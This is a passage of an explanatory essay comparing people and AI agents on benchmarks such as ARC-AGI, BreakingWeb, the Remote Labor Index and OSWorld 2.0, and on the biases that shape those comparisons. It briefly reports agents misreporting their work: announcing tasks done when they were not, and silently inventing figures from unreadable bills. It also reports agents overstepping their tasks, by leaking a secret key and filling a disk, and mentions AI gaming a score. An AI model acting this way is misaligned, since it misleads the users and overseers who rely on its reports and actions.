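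In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of this kind of filtering. They used each of 18 language models to remove the easy questions from four language tests, then scored all the models on the remaining questions. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80 and 90 percent. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, which is only slightly better than guessing. The ranking of the models depended on which one did the filtering. Models also did much worse when the filter was based on the same underlying model as they were.

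The filter also kept a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. People would probably do worse on these questions too. Filtering raises the share of broken tasks in the same way. If 100 of 1,000 tasks are broken and a strong model fails 200, including those 100, keeping only the failed tasks raises the broken share from 10% to 50%.

### Keeping what people solve

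ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles in *H-ARC*, is the best-known benchmark that selects tasks humans can solve. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Each puzzle in the final test sets was solved by at least two people. The best models of May 2025 scored about 3 percent.

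People solved about 66 percent of the test grids they attempted on the puzzles that passed the filter, compared with 62 percent across all the candidates. So the filter raised the average human score only slightly.

A two-solver rule is stricter when fewer people try each puzzle, and that number ranged from two to ten. If 30 percent of people can solve a puzzle, it has a 9 percent chance of passing when two people try it and an 85 percent chance when ten do. LeGris and colleagues similarly expect that their own figure for puzzles with at least one solver would rise if 1,000 people tried each puzzle instead of ten.

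*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) includes a borderline case among its 200 grid puzzles. The puzzle is based on Kepler's second law, under which the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of six participants solved it, so it would have failed a rule requiring two solvers. Chen and colleagues kept it but admitted that it is a little far-fetched.

The puzzles also favor people because, when several rules fit the examples, the correct one is whichever seems most natural to humans. A model could find a different rule that fits every example and still get the puzzle wrong. This standard suits a test of humanlike reasoning better than a test of reasoning in general.

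*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, replaces the puzzles with small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Ten people tried each game, and a game was included only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation reported that people could solve 100 percent of the games, while the best AI systems of March 2026 scored below 1 percent.

These two figures measure different things. To score an agent on a level, the official test divides the human number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person earns 1 percent. The test stops an agent at five times the human number. An agent that finished every level just within that limit would score 4 percent, even though it had solved every game. The human number is the median for people who completed the level, excluding those who failed.

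### Keeping what a program can mark

Most benchmarks also leave out tasks that a program cannot grade. *Humanity's Last Exam* is limited to closed-ended questions, and BrowseComp to questions with one short answer. This excludes much of what people do online, such as writing a tactful complaint to a landlord or choosing a present for a friend.

This filter probably favors agents. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate tasks in fields where they have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. If a program can mark a task, developers can train a model on it by trial and error, and the model can make far more attempts than any person. Narayanan contrasts this with law, where there is no instant way to tell which of a million legal arguments are good.

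### Why scores on filtered tasks rise quickly

In the worked example, a later model might solve everything the old one did and 100 more tasks. On all 1,000 candidates, it would score 70 percent to the old model's 60. On the 400 tasks the old model failed, it would score 25 percent to the old model's zero. A model that is no better overall, but whose failures are unrelated to the old model's, would score 60 percent on those 400. Even the old model might pass a few of them on a second try, if some of its failures were bad luck.

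ARC-AGI scores have risen quickly too. The winner of a 2025 competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, although on a different hidden set from the one where models had scored 3 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score at release in March 2026 was 0.5 percent, but most of the gap with humans closed within six months. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported 62.7 percent with its standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

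Filtering is only part of the explanation, because the foundation designed its puzzles and games to be hard for AI in general rather than selecting tasks that one model had failed. The foundation suspects that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles similar to those in its two older sets. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly used ARC's number codes for colors, such as 3 for green, without being given them. The model had evidently seen ARC material before, but it is unclear how much this raised its score.

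A scaffold can also remove one narrow obstacle. On a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent with a scaffold that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with and without the scaffold.

### The same task on a faulty website

A benchmark can also become harder without any change of tasks. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, kept the tasks and altered the websites. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on working copies of seven sites, including Gmail, Amazon, Reddit and a patient portal. Agents attempt each task once on the normal site and once on an altered one, with the same instruction and the same scoring. The researchers allowed an alteration only if it resembled a real fault and a competent user could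 notice it and work around it. They made changes in four places:

- **Content.** Near-identical products or phishing emails appear among the real ones.
- **Stored data.** The site scrambles dates or hides something the user needs to find first.
- **Network.** A request fails at first, or the site reports "Saved" without saving anything.
- **Page.** A pop-up covers a button, or the page ignores a click.

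A program then checks the site's records. If the task is to mark five unread invoices as read, marking four is a failure, and so is marking all five along with an unrelated message.

Four of the researchers' collaborators attempted 140 of the tasks, chosen to cover every site and difficulty level equally. Each person did 35 tasks on normal sites and 35 on altered ones. The two versions of a task went to different people, so nobody could learn from the normal version before trying the altered one. After each attempt, the site reset and the same person immediately tried again.

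| | Normal site | Altered site | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 |
| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 |

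The agents worked from text outlines of the pages and attempted all 519 tasks, so the comparison with people is inexact. Stronger models have since come out.

On normal sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate was only about four points below that of people on their first attempt, but on altered sites it was 22 points below. Testing only on normal sites would have made the two look nearly equal.

Yin and colleagues describe the agents' drops as three to five times as large as the human drop, but they use people's second attempts. People's first attempts are the fairer comparison because the agents had no memory of earlier runs, and against those the agents' drops are about two to three times as large. The human figure is also uncertain. A drop of ten points is 14 tasks out of 140, and a rough calculation that treats the attempts as independent gives a plausible range of about zero to 20 points.

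GPT-5.4 mini has the smallest drop of the six agents, but mainly because it had the least to lose. It failed 68 percent of the tasks it had solved on the normal site, compared with 42 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Some of these failures would have happened on a repeat of the normal site too.)

The agents' most common mistake was to stop too soon. In 75 percent of the classified failures for these six agents, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on the Amazon copy, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order. For a customer, this is arguably worse than the agent getting stuck, because the customer now believes the return is on its way. The researchers' written instructions had told agents to verify that a task was complete before finishing.

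People's failures look more like scattered lapses. Other people repeated 35 of the task versions, and their results matched the first testers' 69 percent of the time. If both groups passed about 78 percent of the time, their results would match about 66 percent of the time by chance. One person's failure therefore did little to predict whether another would fail, as with most tasks in *Mind2Web 2*.

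The choice of alterations matters as much as the choice of tasks. In a subset of BreakingWeb, sites with only decoy items lowered the pass rate by 4.8 points, while sites with only false confirmations lowered it by 51.5. The same agents would therefore look fairly robust on a benchmark made entirely of decoys, but close to useless on faulty sites if the benchmark used only false confirmations. Without the three most common kinds of alteration, the six agents' pass rates fall by less, between 10 and 19 points.

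Some of the decoys also seem unfair. One task is to add the cheapest electronics item to the cart. The altered site has four products tied at $7.99, but the scoring accepts only the original cable, so a shopper who picks one of the others fails despite following the instruction. Such ties may help explain why people's second-attempt pass rate fell by 15.6 points on tasks where the main difficulty was identifying the right item. They can't explain much of the agents' overall drop, because decoys alone hurt the agents so little.

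### What filtering is good for

Filtering out tasks that models already solve keeps a test informative. If two models score 97 and 98 percent on 1,000 tasks, they solve at least 950 of the same tasks, and running those again can't show which model is better. This matters when tests are expensive, as with ARC-AGI-3, where running a leading model on every task can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

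It can also correct a score that was too high. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) found that many questions in a popular language test were redundant or had accidental patterns that gave away the answer. Removing them typically lowered models' accuracy by 15 to 35 percent. Looking for failures on purpose can also reveal problems developers can fix. For example, BreakingWeb's results suggest that agents should reload the cart or the order page before they announce success.

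A score on filtered tasks cannot show how good a system is overall. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering can remove tests of skills a task requires but the model has already mastered. For example, a shopping benchmark built from Operator's failures would leave out finding the supermarket's website, because Operator did that without trouble.

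To estimate overall performance, researchers also need to know how common the difficult cases are. If one online errand in 50 ran into a fault like those in BreakingWeb, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate would fall from 72.1 percent to about 71.5, and people's from 76.4 to 76.2. If half of errands did, the rates would fall to about 58 percent for Gemini and 71 percent for people. The study did not measure how often real websites go wrong in these ways. Researchers who filter their tasks could reduce the problem by also testing people and agents on a random sample of the tasks they had before filtering. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* similarly suggests frequent tests on ordinary examples and occasional contests to find examples that defeat each system.

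## How do people and agents compare on long, paid and open-ended online work?

The best agent in a 2026 test produced acceptable work on about one in six freelance projects that professionals had already completed. Agents are much faster and cheaper than people, but on long jobs they usually leave something out or get something wrong. How often people would do the same is less clear, because most of these studies use finished professional work as the standard and don't record the professionals' failures.

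### Freelance jobs with a finished example

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 240 freelance jobs. One brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. Another asks for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan and photographs. Most of the jobs came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. These freelancers had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours through the site, so the benchmark compares agents with experienced professionals.

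The professionals said the jobs took them 28.9 hours on average. The median was 11.5 hours, as some very long projects raise the average. These self-reported times are often round numbers, and they are missing for 16 percent of the projects.

Three evaluators read each project's brief, compare the agent's work with the professional's, and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. At the professionals' prices, it would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991.

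Agents had tight limits in that first test. An attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. Agents were told not to ask questions, and one of the scaffolds stopped after an hour by default, whereas most clients would give a freelancer longer than that to redesign a bathroom.

The conditions later became much more generous, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Anthropic's Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and Fable 5 on 15.8 percent. Fable 5 leads the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The leaderboard gives no margin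 of error, but with 240 projects, Fable 5's score is compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 21 percent.

It is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5 percent comes from better models and how much from the extra time, money and reviewing.

At launch, evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupt or empty files in 18 percent. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. The agents succeeded mostly at audio work, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, and at images, report writing and simple web graphics.

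Some newer failures are harder to spot. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the model. The Center for AI Safety also tried cheaper grading by an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older AI models. That judge overrated GPT-5.5, passing it on 17.9 percent of the projects, nearly three times the rate from human evaluators.

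### What would a second freelancer score?

The human standard in this benchmark is perfect by construction, because Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if the professional's work completed it. Clients had already paid for most of the projects. The benchmark leaves out jobs that ended in a refund, a missed deadline or a quarrel. Freelancers presumably also avoided their worst work when choosing which samples to sell.

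A fairer comparison would give each brief to a second freelancer and judge the result in the same way, which Mazeika and colleagues did not do. If the two freelancers were equally good and evaluators always preferred one piece of work to the other, the second freelancer would pass half the time. The real pass rate should be higher, because a tie counts as a pass and evaluators were told to forgive an agent for minor flaws like those in the professional's work, but it could still be well below 100 percent.

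The missing figure hardly affects the current conclusion, since even 50 percent would be far above the agents' 15.8 percent. It will matter more if agents improve, because an agent that passed on 70 percent of the projects might be as good as a typical professional and still look clearly worse than people. Hiring second freelancers for a sample of 40 projects would cost about $25,000 at the average price of $633.

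The choice of projects affects the agents' score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, and this omission lowers the score. But they also left out work that requires a team or conversations with the client. Today's agents might well do badly at that work, in which case leaving it out raises the score.

The evaluators' reliability is also less certain than their 94.4 percent agreement rate suggests, because almost all the work failed. If each evaluator had passed 3 percent of the work at random, two of them would still have agreed about 94 percent of the time. The researchers rechecked every pass, but they checked only 50 random cases for wrongly rejected work. They found none, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8 percent, so the best agent's true score at launch could have been as high as about 8 percent.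 That would still be very low.

### Office tasks and workplace standards

Agents look much better on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) based its tasks on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Graders compare a professional's work with an AI's on the same task and choose the better one. The best models of 2025 were "approaching industry experts" in quality.

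With this method, evaluators can prefer the AI's work to the professional's. If the two were equally good, each would win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so a score of 50 percent means rough equality. On the Remote Labor Index, 50 percent would mean that evaluators had rejected half of the agent's work.

The tasks differ too. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval covers specific kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects take people more than twice as long and more often involve video, 3D models or architectural drawings. The same agent could write a good report and fail to animate an advertisement, so the two results do not contradict each other.

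Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are also better defined and more self-contained than the work usually is, so a high score would not show that an agent could do a whole job.

Epoch AI tried to get closer to testing a whole job by giving six models 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answer "not yet" when asking whether AI could automate Epoch AI's jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even with two newer models included, none of six models met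 the standard for an employee.

That is a sensible standard for an employer, but it describes what managers expect, not how often employees deliver it on the first try.

### Workers and agents on the same 16 tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* is a better test of the claim that people would fail too, because people attempted its tasks. The researchers chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a logo. They hired three Upwork workers for each task, 48 in all, choosing people with relevant experience, good portfolios and good client ratings. Workers could use any software, including AI.

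Four agent systems from mid-2025 did the same tasks as the skilled workers: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands running on each of two models. A program checked the work at several points in each task. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the workers'.

People and agents did the tasks in a similar order, and 83 percent of their main steps matched, but they used very different tools. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people used spreadsheets, presentation software and design tools. Writing a program suits a task like cleaning a large table of data, but it is a poor way to judge whether a page looks right, especially if the agent never looks at the result.

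Agents also made some worse kinds of mistakes. One agent could not read the figures on photographed bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading company reports the user supplied and searched for other copies online. A human worker who could not read a bill would most likely ask for a clearer picture.

The workers often did more than the instructions required. Two out of three workers who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while the agents all made pages for laptops only. A client would notice this kind of difference, but a checklist written in advance can easily omit it.

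Agents were much faster and cheaper than people. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3 percent less time. Workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with the other. Even if the more expensive version succeeded only once in five attempts, each success would cost about $12. However, someone would have to identify the correct attempt, and if the others contained invented figures, that could take longer than doing the task.

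The workers' own use of AI suggests how much time checking and repairing its output can take. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those who used none, but those who let it do the whole task worked 17.7 percent slower, partly because of this checking and repair. This is weak evidence about AI's own effect on speed, because less expert workers were more likely to hand over the whole task.

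Splitting a task between a person and an agent can work better than giving all of it to either one. Manus failed one data task because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7 percent less time than it took a person working alone.

### Desktop jobs that take more than an hour

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, replaces the two-minute tasks of the original OSWorld with 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following the company's guide, finding receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and copying personal details from an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent should do.

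Each job has an average of 27 checkpoints, and an agent completes the job only if it passes all of them. The best agent at launch in June 2026, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the jobs and had a partial score of 54.8 percent. GPT-5.5 completed only 13.0 percent, though its partial score was close, at 49.5 percent. Extra computing mostly increased partial progress and led to few more completed jobs. No model in the breakdown by length completed any job that takes people longer than about two and three-quarter hours.

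Later agents score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports 72.6 percent for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per job and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. These appear to be partial scores, so they should be compared with 54.8 percent rather than 20.6. We can't tell from them how many jobs Astra finished, because a partial score can be far from the share of jobs finished, as it was in EverydayBench.

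Differences in scaffolds also complicate comparisons between agents. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent type commands directly to the operating system as well as use the mouse and keyboard, while most of the official runs used only the mouse and keyboard.

At launch, agents were also expensive. The best one cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed job, while a person earning $40 an hour would cost about $64 for the median job. Astra is probably cheaper than a person, since Aggarwal and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark for $7.39 per job.

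*OSWorld 2.0* reports how long people take but gives no human success rate. Two annotators carried out each job from start to finish, and the researchers then repaired or removed jobs that were unclear or impossible. Like the answer key in *VeriWeb*, this check shows that people can do the jobs, but not how often someone would succeed with only the instructions and one attempt. A person would have 27 checkpoints to pass, so small lapses could easily add up, as they did for people in *Mind2Web 2*.

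Jobs that are quick for people are the best evidence that agents have difficulties people don't. Among jobs that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11 percent were easy for agents (an average partial score above 70 percent) and 44 percent were hard (below 30 percent). In one travel-booking job, an advertisement drifts across the screen while the user tries to close it. A person can follow it with the mouse, but the agent decides where to click from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. A person limited to the same screenshots would probably miss it too, so this failure may come largely from how the agent sees the screen.

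A score based on the finished job can miss harm done along the way. One agent published a project's files as instructed but left a secret access key among them. Another filled the computer's disk with audio files after noticing it was almost full. *OSWorld 2.0* reports such side effects separately. An employer should hold them against an agent, as they would against a human worker.

### What happens to failed attempts in a time horizon

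METR's time horizons put people and agents on a single scale. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Kwa and colleagues measured task lengths by timing professionals, and for most tasks they averaged only the successful attempts.

Suppose ten people try a task. Five finish, taking one, one, two, two and four hours. The other five each give up after three hours, though they would have finished in eight.

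- The average of the five successful times is about 1 hour 45 minutes. (This is the geometric mean, which gives very long times less weight.)
- If everyone had kept going until they finished, the average would have been about 3 hours 45 minutes.
- An employer paying for all ten attempts would have bought 25 hours of work and got five finished tasks, or five hours for each.

Leaving out people's failed attempts usually makes a task look shorter than it is for a typical professional, because slower people are more likely to give up. An agent that completes half of such tasks then gets a horizon of under two hours instead of nearly four, which understates its ability. Including the slow times of contractors who did not know the code has the opposite effect, making tasks look longer and favoring agents.

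A time horizon can also mislead readers about human reliability. METR's professionals succeeded in only 51 percent of their attempts, so the label "two-hour task" does not mean that a professional will reliably complete the task in two hours. An agent that completes half of the two-hour tasks may therefore not be far below the professionals. This comparison is rough, because the 51 percent is an average over tasks of many lengths, and some people may have stopped because the work no longer seemed worth the pay.

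Time horizons don't transfer well to other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken the professionals, and found that agents did no worse on the longer ones. Some work, such as transcribing music or testing a fast video game, is quick for a skilled person but still beyond the agents, while digital art or programming can take a person hours and an agent minutes. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents tended to do worse on longer jobs, but they also found many short ones hard. The kind of work a job involves is therefore a better guide to whether an agent can do it than how long it takes a person.

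### Raising money and running a shop

An open-ended goal has no answer key and no obvious stopping point. In the spring of 2025, AI Village, a public experiment by the organization Sage, gave four agents their own computers and a shared chat and asked them to raise money for charity. They raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. They operated their computers through screenshots, so they had the same trouble with buttons and pop-ups as other agents of the time.

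The experiment had no human control group, so we can't tell whether $2,000 is a good result compared with what people would have raised. A person with a few hundred friends might have raised more in an afternoon. But the agents started without friends or a reputation, and a fair control group would have to do the same. It could be four strangers with new email and social media accounts, working the same hours. Even then, some donors may have given to the agents because they liked the idea of an AI running a fundraiser, an advantage no human group could have.

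Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million online. Very few people could do this, so an agent that failed would be doing no worse than nearly everyone else. The test makes more sense as a warning sign of economically powerful AI than as a measure of ordinary competence.

A single success would also be hard to interpret. If each of 100 agents had a 1 percent chance of making the million through luck, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. Readers would need to know how many agents had tried and how much the others had lost. The same goes for human entrepreneurs, whose successes get more attention than their failures.

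*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests how well an agent runs a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Each part of the job is simple, but agents often do worse as time goes on. Some runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini beat the human baseline, although the agents' results varied more than the researchers would expect from a person.

The human baseline came from one person's single run, so it cannot show how much people vary or whether that person was good at running a shop. Comparing an agent's best runs with one human run also favors the agent. The owner of a real vending machine would also care about the agent's worst runs, since one bankruptcy could wipe out the profit from several good months.

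Newer simulations are longer or more complicated. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, a contest between agents that each run one vending machine, and other simulations of online shops and a supermarket. These simulations score agents mainly by the money they make, but *AutoVend* points out that a final total reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. Having a few dozen people play the same simulation for a share of the profits would make the totals easier to judge and show how many human players go bankrupt.

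## Do people hold AI to a standard they do not apply to humans?

People sometimes judge AI more harshly than they would a person who made the same mistake. But they also tend to expect a lot of AI at first, and can credit it with abilities it lacks. Whether a harsh judgement is unfair depends on its purpose. A higher standard is easier to justify when deciding whether to give an agent a job than when deciding whether it *can* do the job.

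### Babies, chimpanzees and image programs

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should copy the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals, who often have to decide whether a failure shows a lack of ability. For example, babies stared longer at objects floating without support than at objects resting on something, apparently in surprise, which suggests they know that things fall. They still drop their favorite toys, probably because they have poor control of their hands.

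Sometimes a subject still fails a test after an unfair obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

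Firestone recommends three ways to remove excuses from comparisons between people and machines, and gives an example of each from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers required the changes to fool programs that saw pictures through a model of the human retina, the altered cats started to look like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
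- Give people the machine's limits. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a short list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each. People recognize a small piece of a photograph until it shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly fail. Programs declined gradually on the same pieces, which researchers had selected using people. On pieces selected using programs, the programs failed suddenly too.

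One failure remained after this treatment. Nine image-recognition networks could barely judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, the best network's accuracy was still close to chance after a million examples, while people needed six to learn it. Firestone concluded that this was a real difference between people and those networks.

Ruling out the known alternative explanations for a failure makes a lack of ability more likely but can't prove it, because someone may later find another explanation or build a better system. Some researchers thought networks would need feedback connections, which carry signals backwards, to handle visual reasoning tasks. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, argue that such connections might not be necessary. It would be just as hasty to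 assume that every difference comes from unfair testing. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, which discusses Firestone's proposal, leaves open whether networks lack humanlike vision or have only faced unfair tests.

### Comparing machines with an idealised person

Critics can also judge AI unfairly by overrating people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this mistake "anthropofabulation". It combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated view of how well humans perform. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a familiar caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. That difference is easily overlooked by anyone who assumes that human intelligence needs no help from its surroundings.

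Buckner finds the same mistake in several common complaints about neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI. One complaint is that they need far too much practice. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human practice. The eye takes in about ten to twelve separate images a second, and the brain replays experiences during sleep, so ten minutes with a new toy may give a baby tens of thousands of examples to learn from.

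Another complaint is that nobody can tell why a network made its decision, but people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too. In "choice blindness" experiments, a researcher distracts people after they choose something and then hands them a different option. Most people readily explain why they chose the option they were handed.

Critics also object that AI systems exploit a game's scoring instead of playing it properly. Buckner compares this to a trick in the video game *Fallout 4*, in which players build and dismantle copper statues of a baseball player for 12 hours to collect experience points. When people do this, we blame the game's design rather than conclude that they have misunderstood the game.

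These replies show that people have the same faults as AI, but not that they have them to the same degree. For example, Lee Sedol would have had to replay every game of his life in his head about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's practice. The popular defences of AI described in the first section, such as Alexander's dialogue, have the same weakness.

Buckner is more persuasive about words like "real" and "genuine". Some critics say that neural networks don't do "real" learning, which they define as being able to demonstrate what one has learned from formal definitions, as in a mathematical proof, but by that definition children don't really learn to walk. A critic who says that an agent found a research paper without "really" searching for it should say what else a real search involves, so that somebody can test for it in agents and people.

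### Two biases against language models

Millière and Rathkopf describe an asymmetry in research on language models. When psychologists study people, they allow that a person may succeed without having an ability or fail despite having it. Researchers studying language models rarely allow for the second possibility. Millière and Rathkopf call this "auxiliary oversight", which means treating every failure as a lack of ability when something incidental may have caused it. (Lampinen's grammar test, in which a few examples removed the human advantage, is one of their cases.) Their incidental causes include:

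- An extra demand. A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or can check which sentence the model finds more probable. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to answer questions about grammar, as opposed to following it. Plenty of fluent speakers would sympathize.
- Too little processing. An experimental model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars, who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing it favored "jars", and after more rounds it favored "glow sticks".
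- Interference. A network can learn a general method for a kind of arithmetic but still give wrong answers because examples it memorized earlier get in the way. Further training removes the problem.

The other bias they describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that an unfamiliar method can't reflect real ability. A model that adds numbers correctly by a method no human uses can still add, whereas one that only looks up memorized sums can't, because it would fail on new sums. By the same reasoning, an agent that fills in a spreadsheet by writing a program has shown that it can fill in spreadsheets, though not that it can use the menus.

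Neither bias excuses a failure that persists once the obstacle is gone.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

People can also be too generous. The best-known warning is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1904, official investigators concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed.

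The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 talk. She argues that AI researchers do too few experiments like Pfungst's. Her essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that recognized skin cancer in photographs partly by looking for a ruler. Photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

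Mitchell's own group gave simple grid puzzles to three leading reasoning models and some people, asking for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was right, people gave the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the models. A score based only on finished grids would therefore overstate how often the models understood a puzzle as its designer meant it. But some of the models' other rules fitted all the examples, even though the designer hadn't intended them, and dismissing those rules comes close to mechanistic chauvinism.

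Easy test conditions can also make a machine look more capable than it is. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2026) found that recent models matched or beat people under conditions that suited the models, but had trouble with certain real-world categories unless they received extra training or task-specific instructions.

A good way to test whether an agent's strange method has been judged too harshly or too generously is to change details that should not matter, such as the shop, the layout and the list. If the method keeps working, it is unfair to dismiss it. If it stops working, the earlier success was probably narrower than it looked.

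### What people expect AI to be able to do

People tend to think highly of an AI before they see it make mistakes. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants guessed how many of 12 trivia questions they, another person, and an AI would each answer correctly. In 1,072 assessments made without feedback, they expected the AI to do much better than other people, and other people to do better than they would themselves.

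People can be less impressed by AI once they have seen results. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), participants looked for blocked blood vessels with help from an AI. Those who received feedback after every decision rated the AI's performance significantly below their own. The tasks in the two studies were too different to show that feedback caused the difference, and people may also be more modest about trivia.

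Both studies were about how good the AI was overall. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined how people generalize from one answer to another. They asked paid online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of test, including law, mathematics and literature.

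For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, their reasoning was consistent enough for a computer program to predict. For instance, someone might expect a model that can do college physics to manage elementary arithmetic, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. We would judge a person the same way, but this reasoning can be badly wrong when applied to a machine whose abilities follow a less regular pattern.

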